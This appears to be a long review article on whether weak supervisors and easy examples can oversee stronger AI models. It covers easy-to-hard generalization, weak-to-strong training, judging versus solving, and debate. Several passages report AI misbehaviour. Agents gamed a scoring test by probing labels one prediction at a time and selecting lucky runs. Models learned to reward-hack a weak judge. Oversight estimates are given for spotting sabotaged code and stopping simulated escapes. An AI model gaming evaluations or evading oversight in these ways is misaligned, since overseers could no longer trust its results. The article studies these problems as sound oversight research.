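Hase and colleagues tested a model on hard questions in three conditions: after it had seen easy questions with answers, after it had seen hard questions with answers, and with no examples at all. They then calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

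share of the gap recovered = (score with easy examples − score with none) / (score with hard examples − score with none)

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the share is 80%.

The main results come from Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta. Hase and colleagues put up to ten solved examples in its prompt and left the model itself unchanged.

| Questions | What made a question hard | Share recovered | 95% margin |
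|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% | ±10 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98% | ±36 |
| ARC | Type of thinking required | 100% | ±20 |
| MMLU (five sciences) | College, not high school | 97% | ±59 |
| StrategyQA (trivia) | Reasoning steps | 72% | ±93 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 |

Training on easy examples did nearly as well as training on hard ones, but some of the margins of error are very wide, and the range for StrategyQA includes both zero and 100%. Hase and colleagues call the results statistically significant, although those for MMLU and StrategyQA do not meet the usual 5% threshold. The evidence from ARC is much stronger. When the test included questions of every difficulty, the margins of error shrank and all six shares were 87% or higher.

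They also used a seventh measure, which counted a question as hard if four weaker models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, gave the correct answer a low probability. This was meant to imitate situations where people can't label the problems they want a stronger model to solve. The share recovered stayed high on this measure too, so letting weaker models define difficulty doesn't by itself make the effect disappear.

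Training on easy problems carried over less well when the difference in difficulty was larger. On college science questions, prompting with eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap. Prompting with third-grade questions, which an eight-year-old could label, still recovered 57%, a large share for such easy examples.

Easy examples can work better than hard ones if their labels are cleaner. In one test on MMLU, training on easy questions with 10% wrong labels gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions with 20% wrong labels.

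Hase and colleagues think that a few easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and they don't claim that the examples teach it new skills. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions before.

### Reward models trained on easier mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, started from the idea that judging a solution is easier than producing one. They used MATH, the collection of competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels, with solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They trained a *reward model* on the easier levels to score the steps of a solution, then used it to judge another model's attempts at problems of all levels.

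The abstract highlights a 7-billion-parameter model that reached 34.0% on a 500-problem test with human supervision only on easy problems. The previous best result from reinforcement learning on all levels was 33.0%. Splitting the score by level makes it less impressive:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions from levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
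| The same, then reinforcement learning with the reward model on all levels | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Imitating solutions from all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

These percentages imply that the test had about 260 hard problems, so reinforcement learning raised the number solved from 39 to 42. Nearly all of the improvement was on the easy levels. With a different set of solutions, the score on hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, a gain of about seven problems.

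The reward model was more useful for choosing among finished solutions. Sun and colleagues had a model write many solutions to each problem, then chose the answer by a vote that gave more weight to solutions the reward model scored highly. The weighted vote beat an ordinary majority vote, by a larger margin on the harder levels.

They found something similar in programming. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on introductory problems fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with its single most likely answer. When a reward model, also trained on introductory problems, picked the best of 16 attempts, the figure rose to 10.7%. So the ability to judge solutions seems to have carried over better than the ability to write them, which is encouraging for oversight. But the models in both early studies were much weaker than current ones, and in the mathematics experiment even training on hard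 solutions did not help with hard problems.

### Ten levels of difficulty for models

Kordi and colleagues suspected that earlier studies disagreed partly because they relied on human ideas of difficulty. They collected the results of thousands of language models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard and fitted the Rasch model to them. They then sorted the examples in each of six datasets by difficulty and divided them into ten equal bins.

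| Dataset | Models | Questions | Questions per bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 4,433 | 756 | about 76 |
| ARC | 5,611 | 1,170 | 117 |
| GSM8K | 5,870 | 1,319 | about 132 |
| MATH, level 5 only | 4,437 | 1,324 | about 132 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 4,354 | 5,250 | 525 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 4,359 | 12,032 | about 1,203 |

The ranking seems to measure difficulty for models well. Fitting it to a random quarter of the models gave almost exactly the same order. Two newer Qwen3 models, which were not in the data, also did worse as the bins got harder.

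Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and compared its scores with those from before fine-tuning. They repeated this for every bin, with seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The gains were mostly small and shrank as the training and test bins got further apart in difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins but much worse on the harder half. On ARC, training on any bin changed almost nothing. The results were most encouraging on GSM8K, where the Qwen models improved moderately, but the Llama models gained nothing on most bins.

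Kordi and colleagues found that training on hard questions could also hurt performance: on BBH, models trained on the hardest bins did worse on easy questions than they had before training. Pikus and colleagues got their best results from the hardest problems, but they used reinforcement learning, while Kordi and colleagues trained models to imitate answers.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how well training carries over in either direction.

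### How far the two sets of results conflict

The two teams' results conflict partly because they measured success differently. Suppose a model scores 40% on hard questions before training, 42% after training on easy ones and 42.5% after training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues would correctly report that easy training recovered 80% of the gain from hard training, and Kordi and colleagues would correctly report a gain of two percentage points from easy training.

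Kordi and colleagues don't report scores for the bin a model trained on, because the model had already seen those answers. So their results have no direct equivalent of the "hard examples" score that Hase and colleagues used for comparison. If no training helps much on the hardest questions, a small gain from training on easy ones is weak evidence about whether easy labels are a good substitute for hard ones.

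The starting models also differed. Kordi and colleagues used models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, while the main results from Hase and colleagues come from a model without that training. If easy examples work by drawing out what a model already knows, there may have been less left to draw out of the models Kordi and colleagues used.

Small bins are another reason for caution. Kordi and colleagues dropped two more datasets from their main results because bins of fewer than 55 questions gave no meaningful evidence of learning, and MuSR's bins are not much bigger, at about 76 questions. Small bins also make test scores noisier. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points on 76 questions, compared with about 3 points on 1,203. But bin size can't fully explain why gains faded with distance, since they also faded on MMLU-Pro, which had the largest bins.

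Questions of similar difficulty may also be alike in other ways. BBH mixes many kinds of task, and one question in its easiest bin asks for the value of a short logical expression. If questions of the same kind cluster in neighbouring bins, a model trained on one bin gets practice at the tasks in the next bin, but not at those in bins further away. The gains would then be smaller in more distant bins even if difficulty had no effect. Repeating the experiment with a single kind of task would test this.

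Fine-tuning on MATH's own solutions made every model worse, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct model-written solutions where they had them. Models probably solved the hardest questions least often, so the hardest bins may have kept more of the original solutions.

Flawed questions are another possible explanation, because a wrong answer key can make a question look difficult under the Rasch model. If a fifth of the keys in a test bin were wrong, a real gain of ten points would be measured as about eight. Kordi and colleagues found five mislabelled questions in GSM8K's hardest bin, just under 4%, and no sign of systematic mislabelling in the samples they reviewed from other datasets. That is reassuring for GSM8K, but they give no counts for the others. They also mention questions that none of the models could answer. If any of those are multiple-choice, their keys are worth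 rechecking, because some of the thousands of models should have picked the right option by luck.

### Hard for models but easy to label

A more basic problem is that oversight concerns tasks that *people* can't label, and these may not be the tasks that models get wrong. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty scores with several human-based measures and found mostly weak correlations:

| Dataset | Measure | Correlation with difficulty for models |
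|---|---|---|
| MATH | Length of answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | Length of question | 0.42 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR | Length of answer | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro | Length of answer | −0.28 |

Length is a crude measure of human difficulty, so these numbers don't prove that people and models find different questions hard. But school grade, a better measure, was only weakly related to difficulty for models on ARC and hardly related on MMLU-Pro. The MATH figures come only from level 5 problems, and such a narrow range tends to weaken correlations. Because all of these problems are level 5, Sun and colleagues would have called even those in the easiest MATH bin hard.

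One question in the hardest bin for MMLU-Pro is at high-school level. It asks how many people a pollster must survey for a margin of error of 2.5 points at 95% confidence. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, so the pollster needs 1,537 people, but 1,536 is also among the options. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. Someone who has taken a statistics course could label it correctly.

The reverse happens too. A postgraduate question about a coating method called High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering was in an easiest bin. One of the options mentions "short, intense plasma pulses", so the name of the method gives away the answer.

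Real exam results are a better comparison than length or school grade. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimated question difficulty by fitting the Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models on four exams. It compared these estimates with difficulties measured on real test-takers, including more than 300 medical students for each question on the US medical licensing exam. The correlation was 0.13 for the medical exam and 0.39 for SAT mathematics, with the other two exams in between.

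The models often solved questions that people found hard. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by more than 90% of the models. The opposite was rare, with most models failing at most 1.3% of the questions that people found easiest. Li and colleagues don't say what share of all the models' failures those questions made up, so a question that a model failed could still be fairly likely to be easy for people.

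High scores also lower the correlations. More than 90% of the models solved three quarters of the medical questions, leaving little difference in difficulty to compare. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) warns that difficulty estimates become unreliable when nearly every simulated test-taker answers correctly. It also reports that, in earlier results, models often preserved much of the human order of difficulty, but the degree varied widely across subjects and tests.

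The ten-bin experiment therefore tests whether training on questions that models usually get right helps with questions they usually get wrong. This is useful for choosing training data. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because when people can correctly label the questions that models fail, they can train models on those labels instead of relying on carry-over from easy questions. The splits used by Hase and Sun and their colleagues come closer to the oversight problem, although people still had to be able to label the hard questions to score the models' answers.

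### Reading the answer from inside the model

If a model already represents the answer to a hard question internally, easy examples might be enough to extract it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this with models they had trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, when an addition problem contained "Bob", the models accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

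The team then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. They trained it only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt. On hard questions with Bob in the prompt, the best type of probe recovered 75% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful cases.

Mallen and colleagues used models to define difficulty for only three of the 12 datasets. They scored each question in those three by how badly models in the Pythia family predicted the correct answer, averaged over sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters were also among those tested, so difficulty was not defined only by weaker models. For the other datasets, the team measured difficulty by the size of the numbers, the population of a city or the number of ratings a book had received. They called the easiest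 quarter of each dataset "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard".

The best type of probe recovered 40%, 92% and 86% of the gap on the three datasets scored by Pythia, and between 49% and 88% on the five arithmetic datasets. The results show no obvious difference between the two ways of defining difficulty, but there are too few datasets to be sure. Mallen and colleagues also warn against using their models' scores to judge how hard the questions are for people, who could label even the hardest sums with a calculator.

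### Experiments from 2026

More recent work suggests that the training method matters as much as the definition of difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simpler tasks and tested them on more complex ones. GRPO worked best, and every method improved results on the harder tasks except plain fine-tuning on example answers, which is close to what Kordi and colleagues did.

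*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used GRPO to train small models on either GSM8K's grade-school problems or the harder problems in MATH, then tested them all on MATH problems with numerical answers:

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on MATH levels 1–3 | Trained on MATH levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 44.6% | 39.4% | 39.0% |
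| 3 billion | 54.1% | 50.4% | 51.2% |

The two larger models did better on MATH after training on the easier dataset. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better even on the hardest algebra problems, scoring 27.3% compared with 21.7%. The smallest model did worse, perhaps because it didn't yet have the skills that easy problems could bring out.

Difficulty can also be set by how a problem is constructed, without human ratings or model results. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with three turns also solved some scrambled with four or five.

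*POPE* (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning on a mix of 256 easy and 256 hard problems, then measured how often at least one of 32 attempts at a hard problem succeeded. The easy problems sped up progress at first, but the model ended up solving fewer hard problems than one trained on the hard problems alone. Practice on easy problems evidently didn't help the model find solutions it had been unable to reach.

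Simplifying the hard problems themselves may help. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took problems that a model could not solve, rewrote them in easier formats, and trained the model on its correct solutions to the rewritten problems. The model then did better on the original versions. But the method requires knowing which solutions are correct, so it can't replace labels on tasks that people can't check.

Training on a mixture of difficulties often seems safest when labels are available. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model learned from a teacher model's feedback on the student's own attempts. Students trained only on grade-school problems or only on very hard mathematics could still learn, but generally did worse than those trained on a broad mixture.

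None of these studies repeats the ten-bin experiment, so its results still need a direct replication. The evidence fits the hypothesis that training on easy problems works well when a model already has most of the ability a hard task requires, and poorly when it doesn't. This would explain the strong results from ten examples in a prompt, the failure of the smallest model on MATH and the negative result in *POPE*. But the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

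If it is right, easy labels could be enough for tasks that people find hard but models can already do, such as many of the medical exam questions. Developers would still need to check whether the training had carried over to tasks without an answer key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests scalable oversight methods for that check, but cautions that it is unclear whether they work on research tasks where good answers are hard to define.

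## What a weak supervisor's failures say about oversight

A set of questions chosen because a model failed them shows what that model could not answer, but an overseer has to judge answers it did not write. How well a model's failures at answering predict its failures at judging depends on how closely the two skills are correlated.

### Solving and judging are different skills

| | Can judge a proposed answer | Cannot judge a proposed answer |
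|---|---|---|
| Can solve the item | A pupil who knows long division checks a classmate's sum | A small model completes a computer task once in 32 attempts but approves nearly all of its failures |
| Cannot solve the item | Someone who can't find the factors of a large number multiplies two proposed factors together | Someone with no training in physics compares two answers to a graduate-level question |

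Selecting problems that a weaker model fails at keeps both the factoring problem, which is easy to oversee, and the physics question, which is not. It may drop the computer task, because the weaker model sometimes solves it.

The computer task is a real case from *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026). The small model Qwen3.5-9B attempted it 32 times and succeeded once, but rated 31 of its attempts as successes. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, picked out the one real success from the same 32 attempts.

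The difference was smaller across a set of 100 such tasks. Qwen made 32 attempts at each task, and a judge chose one of them. A perfect judge would have picked a successful attempt on 85% of the tasks, and a random choice would have picked one on 42%. Qwen picked one on 54% and GLM-5.2 on 65%. Both judged from a written record of each attempt, so the results might change if the judge could run its own tests.

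Overseers can usually run code, search the web or pay a specialist to look at one step before they judge an answer. An item tests a new oversight method only if the overseer still can't judge it with this kind of help. Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with even an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided. A list of the questions these people failed on their own would have overstated how much they couldn't oversee.

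*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) works out when an overseer should use a more expensive checker. If a cheap check gives each answer a reliable probability of being right, the best policy is to accept answers with a high probability, reject those with a low one, and send the rest to the more expensive checker. But reliable probabilities are not enough. If a model is right 60% of the time and the check gives every answer a 60% chance, the check is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the overseer decide which answers to trust.

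### How closely judging follows solving

If models could judge exactly the items they could solve, a list of failures would be a good guide to oversight. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, tested this with 350 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to difficult questions. They asked models to pick the right answer, and separately to solve the questions themselves. Overall, three of the four models scored within about two points on the two tasks, but the subjects differed:

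| Model | Maths, solving | Maths, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 70% | 67% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% |

There were only 56 maths pairs and 42 coding pairs, so GPT-4o's differences amount to nine maths pairs and six coding pairs, but the differences are in the same direction for all four models. The scoring method also lowers the judging scores relative to the solving scores, because Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the judge chose correctly both times. A judge that guessed at random each time would score about 25%, which is roughly what Gemini scored on coding problems that it could often solve itself.

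JudgeBench includes only questions that GPT-4o, which wrote all the answers, got right on some attempts and wrong on others. It therefore leaves out the questions GPT-4o never solves, which are the ones an oversight researcher would most like to know about.

Scores also depended on which model wrote the answers being judged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on a second set built from its own answers, while GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's. If judging its own answers lowers each model's score by the same amount, that amount is about 8 points, and Claude's pairs are about 11 points harder for other reasons.

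In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured separately how often models accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones, which a single score combines. They had 15 models check one another's work and defined a problem's difficulty by the models' average pass rate. Models accepted fewer right answers as problems got harder. The checkers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were judging, so a checker that couldn't solve the problem would reject a correct solution. On hard problems, 39% of these wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the checker's own answer.

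How often models rejected wrong answers depended mostly on which model had written them, and difficulty had no consistent effect. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those made by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

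A weak model's failure on a problem helps predict whether it will reject a good answer, but is much less useful for predicting whether it will catch a bad one. This is a serious problem for using failures to choose oversight tests, because an overseer's main job is to catch a strong model's bad answers. A test therefore needs both hard questions and wrong answers from the kind of model people want to oversee.

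Better solvers are usually better judges, but Zhou and colleagues found that being a better solver helped little on the hardest problems. Judging accuracy levelled off at about 65% in maths, compared with 50% for guessing, and hardly rose in the other subjects.

Training can also improve one skill without the other. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems did not make it equally better at judging its own solutions, but training it only to judge them improved its solving about as much as training on solving did. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a clear gap between recognising and recalling facts, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training.

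Whether an overseer succeeds also depends on the form the oversight takes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rated models with the Elo system from chess, in which

chance that the weaker player wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(rating gap / 400))

Engels and colleagues rated models' general ability using people's votes on a public website, then rated the same models as overseers and as opponents in four games. A 400-point gap in such ratings gives the weaker player about a 9% chance of winning. From the ratings, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability, allowing for a chain of intermediate models that each oversee the next. The estimate was 51.7% for judging a debate, 13.5% for finding a traitor in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code and 9.4% for stopping a simulated escape.

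Debate came out far ahead because models with more general ability were better judges but hardly better at winning debates. The debate setup assumed that the two sides would oppose each other rather than cooperate to mislead the judge. Success rates ranged from 9% to 52% for the same gap in ability, so we can't predict much about whether oversight will succeed from knowing only that the overseer is weaker.

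### Training a strong model on weak labels

In weak-to-strong experiments, a larger model, the *student*, learns from a weaker supervisor's labels. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), researchers usually create the supervisor by training a small model on correct labels. The *ceiling* is the larger model's score when it is trained on correct labels instead. The performance gap recovered is the student's gain over the supervisor's score, divided by the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling.

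Suppose the weak model is right on 60 of 100 items. The student gets 90% of those 60 and 45% of the other 40, which is 54 + 18 = 72 items. If the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 60% of the gap. Now add a second student:

| | Items the weak model got right | Items the weak model got wrong | All items | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
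| Student A | 90% | 45% | 72% | 60% |
| Student B | 70% | 60% | 66% | 30% |

If we tested only on the items the weak model failed, Student A would score 45%, and we would not see the six items it lost elsewhere. Student B would score higher than A, even though it recovered only half as much of the gap.

Yes-or-no tasks make the problem worse. When the weak model is wrong on such a task, the other answer is right, so a student that tossed a coin would score 50% on the weak model's failures and beat Student A. The coin would also score 50% on all 100 items, ten points below the weak model. Researchers therefore need to score the student on the weak model's successes as well as its failures, to find out which items the student gets wrong that the weak model got right.

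### Which mistakes a student copies

Supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Suppose a weak model labels 1,000 yes-or-no items and gets 300 wrong. If the mistakes are random, about 70% of the labels on any group of similar items are right. No simple rule predicts where the wrong labels will be, so the student does best by learning the rule that fits the majority of labels, and it could get nearly all 1,000 items right.

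Now suppose that all 300 mistakes are on sentences with a double negative, and that the weak model gets every such sentence wrong. The labels then follow a consistent but false rule. A student that learns to predict the labels will learn that rule too, and will be right 70% of the time, like its supervisor.

Random errors in the weak model's labels cancel out only if the strong model doesn't memorise them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that training should stop before the strong model overfits the weak labels. It also finds that the weak model's accuracy and calibration limit how good the strong model can become.

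Human supervisors make systematic errors too. Tan and colleagues point out that people may prefer an answer because it is longer or sounds more plausible. If most raters share that preference, collecting more ratings won't correct for it, and a model trained on the ratings will learn to write long, plausible-sounding answers.

Failure selection can help find the weak model's systematic errors, which a student is likely to copy. If the weak model attempts each item many times, most of the items it fails every time will be ones with these errors. The rest include items with wrong answer keys, so someone would have to check the keys before attributing a failure to the student.

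### From Burns and colleagues to automated researchers

In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied how far strong models imitate the mistakes of their weaker supervisors. They added a training term that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, so that it can depart from a label to which it assigns low probability. This improved results on most of their 22 language tasks. It should help most where the strong model already favours the right answer, and it could do harm where the strong model makes the same error as the supervisor.

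The benefit of weak labels also depends on how weak the supervisor is. On an image benchmark, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the student recovered steadily less of the performance gap as the supervisor fell further behind it. A good result with two models of similar ability is therefore weak evidence that people can supervise a system far more capable than they are.

The highest score comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. A student model with four billion parameters had to learn from a supervisor with half a billion how to judge which of two chatbot responses was better. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

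Several of the agents' methods used the strong model to decide which weak labels to distrust. One checked whether items that the strong model represented in similar ways had the same label, then trained on the half of the data whose labels best matched those of similar items. This method tried to find the supervisor's mistakes directly, without access to the correct answers, and it recovered 75% of the gap.

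The 97% is partly a product of the test, which let the agents submit predictions as often as they liked and scored each submission. Some agents picked lucky training runs, and some changed one prediction at a time to work out the correct label. But the best method also worked on maths and coding tasks that the agents had not tuned it for, so it did more than exploit one test. Another method worked on maths but failed on coding.

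When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough. One method nearly closed the gap between two small models, but no equivalent has yet been demonstrated at full scale.

### Questions chosen because the judge fails

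Other oversight experiments try to help the judge decide. They need questions that the judge can't answer without help, and researchers have found these in different ways.

GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, meant to be ones that experts in a subject answer correctly and that skilled people from other fields get wrong even with full access to the web. Such a failure is much closer to the oversight problem than a single model's failure, because the non-experts had ordinary help. But they had to answer the questions themselves, and someone who can't do that might still choose correctly after hearing an argument for each of the four options.

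*Debate* is meant to supply those arguments. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks one. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer. Many debate studies used hard questions from QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. Most people got these questions wrong when rushed, but people with enough time answered them correctly. In the debates, the debaters could read the passage but the judge could not.

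A judge in that position fails for lack of information rather than ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped when the passage was hidden from the judge, but helped less when the judge could read it. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found smaller benefits or none on tasks where the judge could see everything, such as mathematics and coding. Some of debate's early success therefore came from debaters quoting evidence the judge hadn't seen.

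Comparing debate with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse under consultancy in experiments that assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A consultant that has to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen gives unusually bad advice.

Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. The judge saw the whole problem, one model proposed its own answer, and a critic was free to agree or disagree. The last column gives the gain over consultancy in points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to judging right and wrong answers well:

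| Debater and judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The judge's failures at solving problems don't predict where debate helps. Among the code pairs, the judge furthest behind its debater at solving problems gained nothing from debate. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at *judging* the proposed answer, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With only five pairs, this is a hypothesis, but researchers can test it before they rely on debate.

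Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. A different format may suit very weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing. For one pair of models, this did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges but about 3% worse with stronger ones.

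Training a model to win a weak judge's approval can raise approval without raising correctness. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a critic during training helps. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the mathematics problems itself. A stronger model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when it trained with this judge alone, 74.7% when a critic took part, and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers. The critic's benefit lasted through further training. An extra rebuttal did not help the standard judge, but it did help when the researchers weakened the judge further.

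Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the gap, measured from the model trained without a critic. Weak-to-strong experiments measure the gap from the weak supervisor's own performance, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with this one. Measured from the judge's own 67%, the share of the gap recovered would be about 76% with the critic and 56% without.

### Whether a weak model can stand in for a person

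Most of these experiments use a model as the judge because models are cheap and available. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates with human and model judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge chose one statement from the pair before reading the debate and again afterward.

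| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement for people was statistically significant, but the percentages are consistent with a group of only 92, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. Guessing would give 50%, so debate moved people from a little below chance to a little above it. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was just short of the usual threshold for significance.

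The models also started with much higher accuracy than the people. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 already knew most of the answers, so their scores had less room to rise and more room to fall. Testing each model only on the questions it got wrong beforehand would adjust for this, but it would hide the cases where a debate led the model to give up a right answer. Suppose a judge is right on 85 of 100 questions, and after a debate it corrects four mistakes but abandons ten right answers. Its accuracy falls to 79%, but its score on the 15 questions it originally got wrong rises from zero to 27%, which makes the debate look helpful.

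Weighting and combining people's votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining model judges improved accuracy significantly, even with more judges. This fits the earlier evidence that models share many of their mistakes, which voting can't correct.

A model judge may be too lenient towards its relatives in particular. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a checker helps as:

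gain = share of accepted answers that are right − solver's accuracy

Suppose a solver is right on 60 of 100 problems and the checker accepts 54 of those right answers. If the checker also accepts 16 of the 40 wrong answers, 54 of the 70 accepted answers are right, or 77%, which is 17 points higher than the solver's 60%. If it accepts 36 of the wrong answers, 54 of the 90 accepted answers are right, which is still 60%.

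Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found that checking answers helped least when models checked their own and most when they checked answers from an unrelated model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family. As described earlier, Goel and colleagues also found a bias towards similar models. In an experiment that pairs a small model with a larger one from the same family, the small model may therefore miss errors that a person would notice.

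A person would miss some errors that a weaker model would catch, and the evidence on exam questions suggests that the two often find different things hard. Using a weaker model to stand in for the future overseer is therefore most convincing when that overseer will also be a model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a human overseeing a superhuman system might fail in different ways from their model judge, but they point out that developers may well use each generation of models to oversee the next.

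## Measuring difficulty without relying on one model

People who build sets of hard questions can correct much of what goes wrong when a single model selects them. Each of the several available methods addresses only some of the reasons a model fails a question, so the right choice depends on which problem matters most.

### Keep some of the questions the model passed

In the worked example with 1,000 questions, the filter model solved 855 and failed 145. Suppose the builder keeps all 145 failures and a random fifth of the passes, which is 171 questions. Each of those 171 stands for five questions in the pool, so it gets a weight of five:

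estimated pool score = (correct failures + 5 × correct passes) / 1,000

If a new model gets 60 of the failures and 165 of the sampled passes right, its estimated score is (60 + 5 × 165) / 1,000, or 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for the filter model. Testing on the failures alone would show a rise from 0 to 41% and would leave out any questions that the filter model got right but the new model gets wrong. The new model missed six of the sampled passes, which suggests about 30 such losses in the whole pool and a net gain of about 30 questions.

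The estimate of 30 losses is based on only six wrong answers, so its margin of error is about 21 questions either way, or 2 points on the overall score. A gain of 3 points only just exceeds that margin. Keeping more of the passes would narrow it.

Weighting also removes the false progress caused by luck. In the earlier example with 500 easier and 500 harder items, the filter model got 90 right (18%) when it retook the 500 items it had failed. If it also retook the 500 it had passed, it would get about 410 right. Its total would then be about 500 out of 1,000, the same as its first score, because lucky passes and unlucky failures cancel out.

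Flawed questions stay in the test, but their share of the total weight falls from 34% back to 5%. Questions in the filter model's blind spots also stay, but have no more influence than they had in the pool, so the weighted score is fair to models whether or not they share those blind spots.

The weighted score works best alongside the score on the questions the weaker model failed, as a check on what that score leaves out. It can't replace that score, because it is as saturated as the original pool. The builder has to decide to use the weighted score before discarding the questions the weaker model passed. SMART filtering already keeps a random 10% of its easiest questions, so giving each of those a weight of ten would correct for the ones it removed.

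### Use many models

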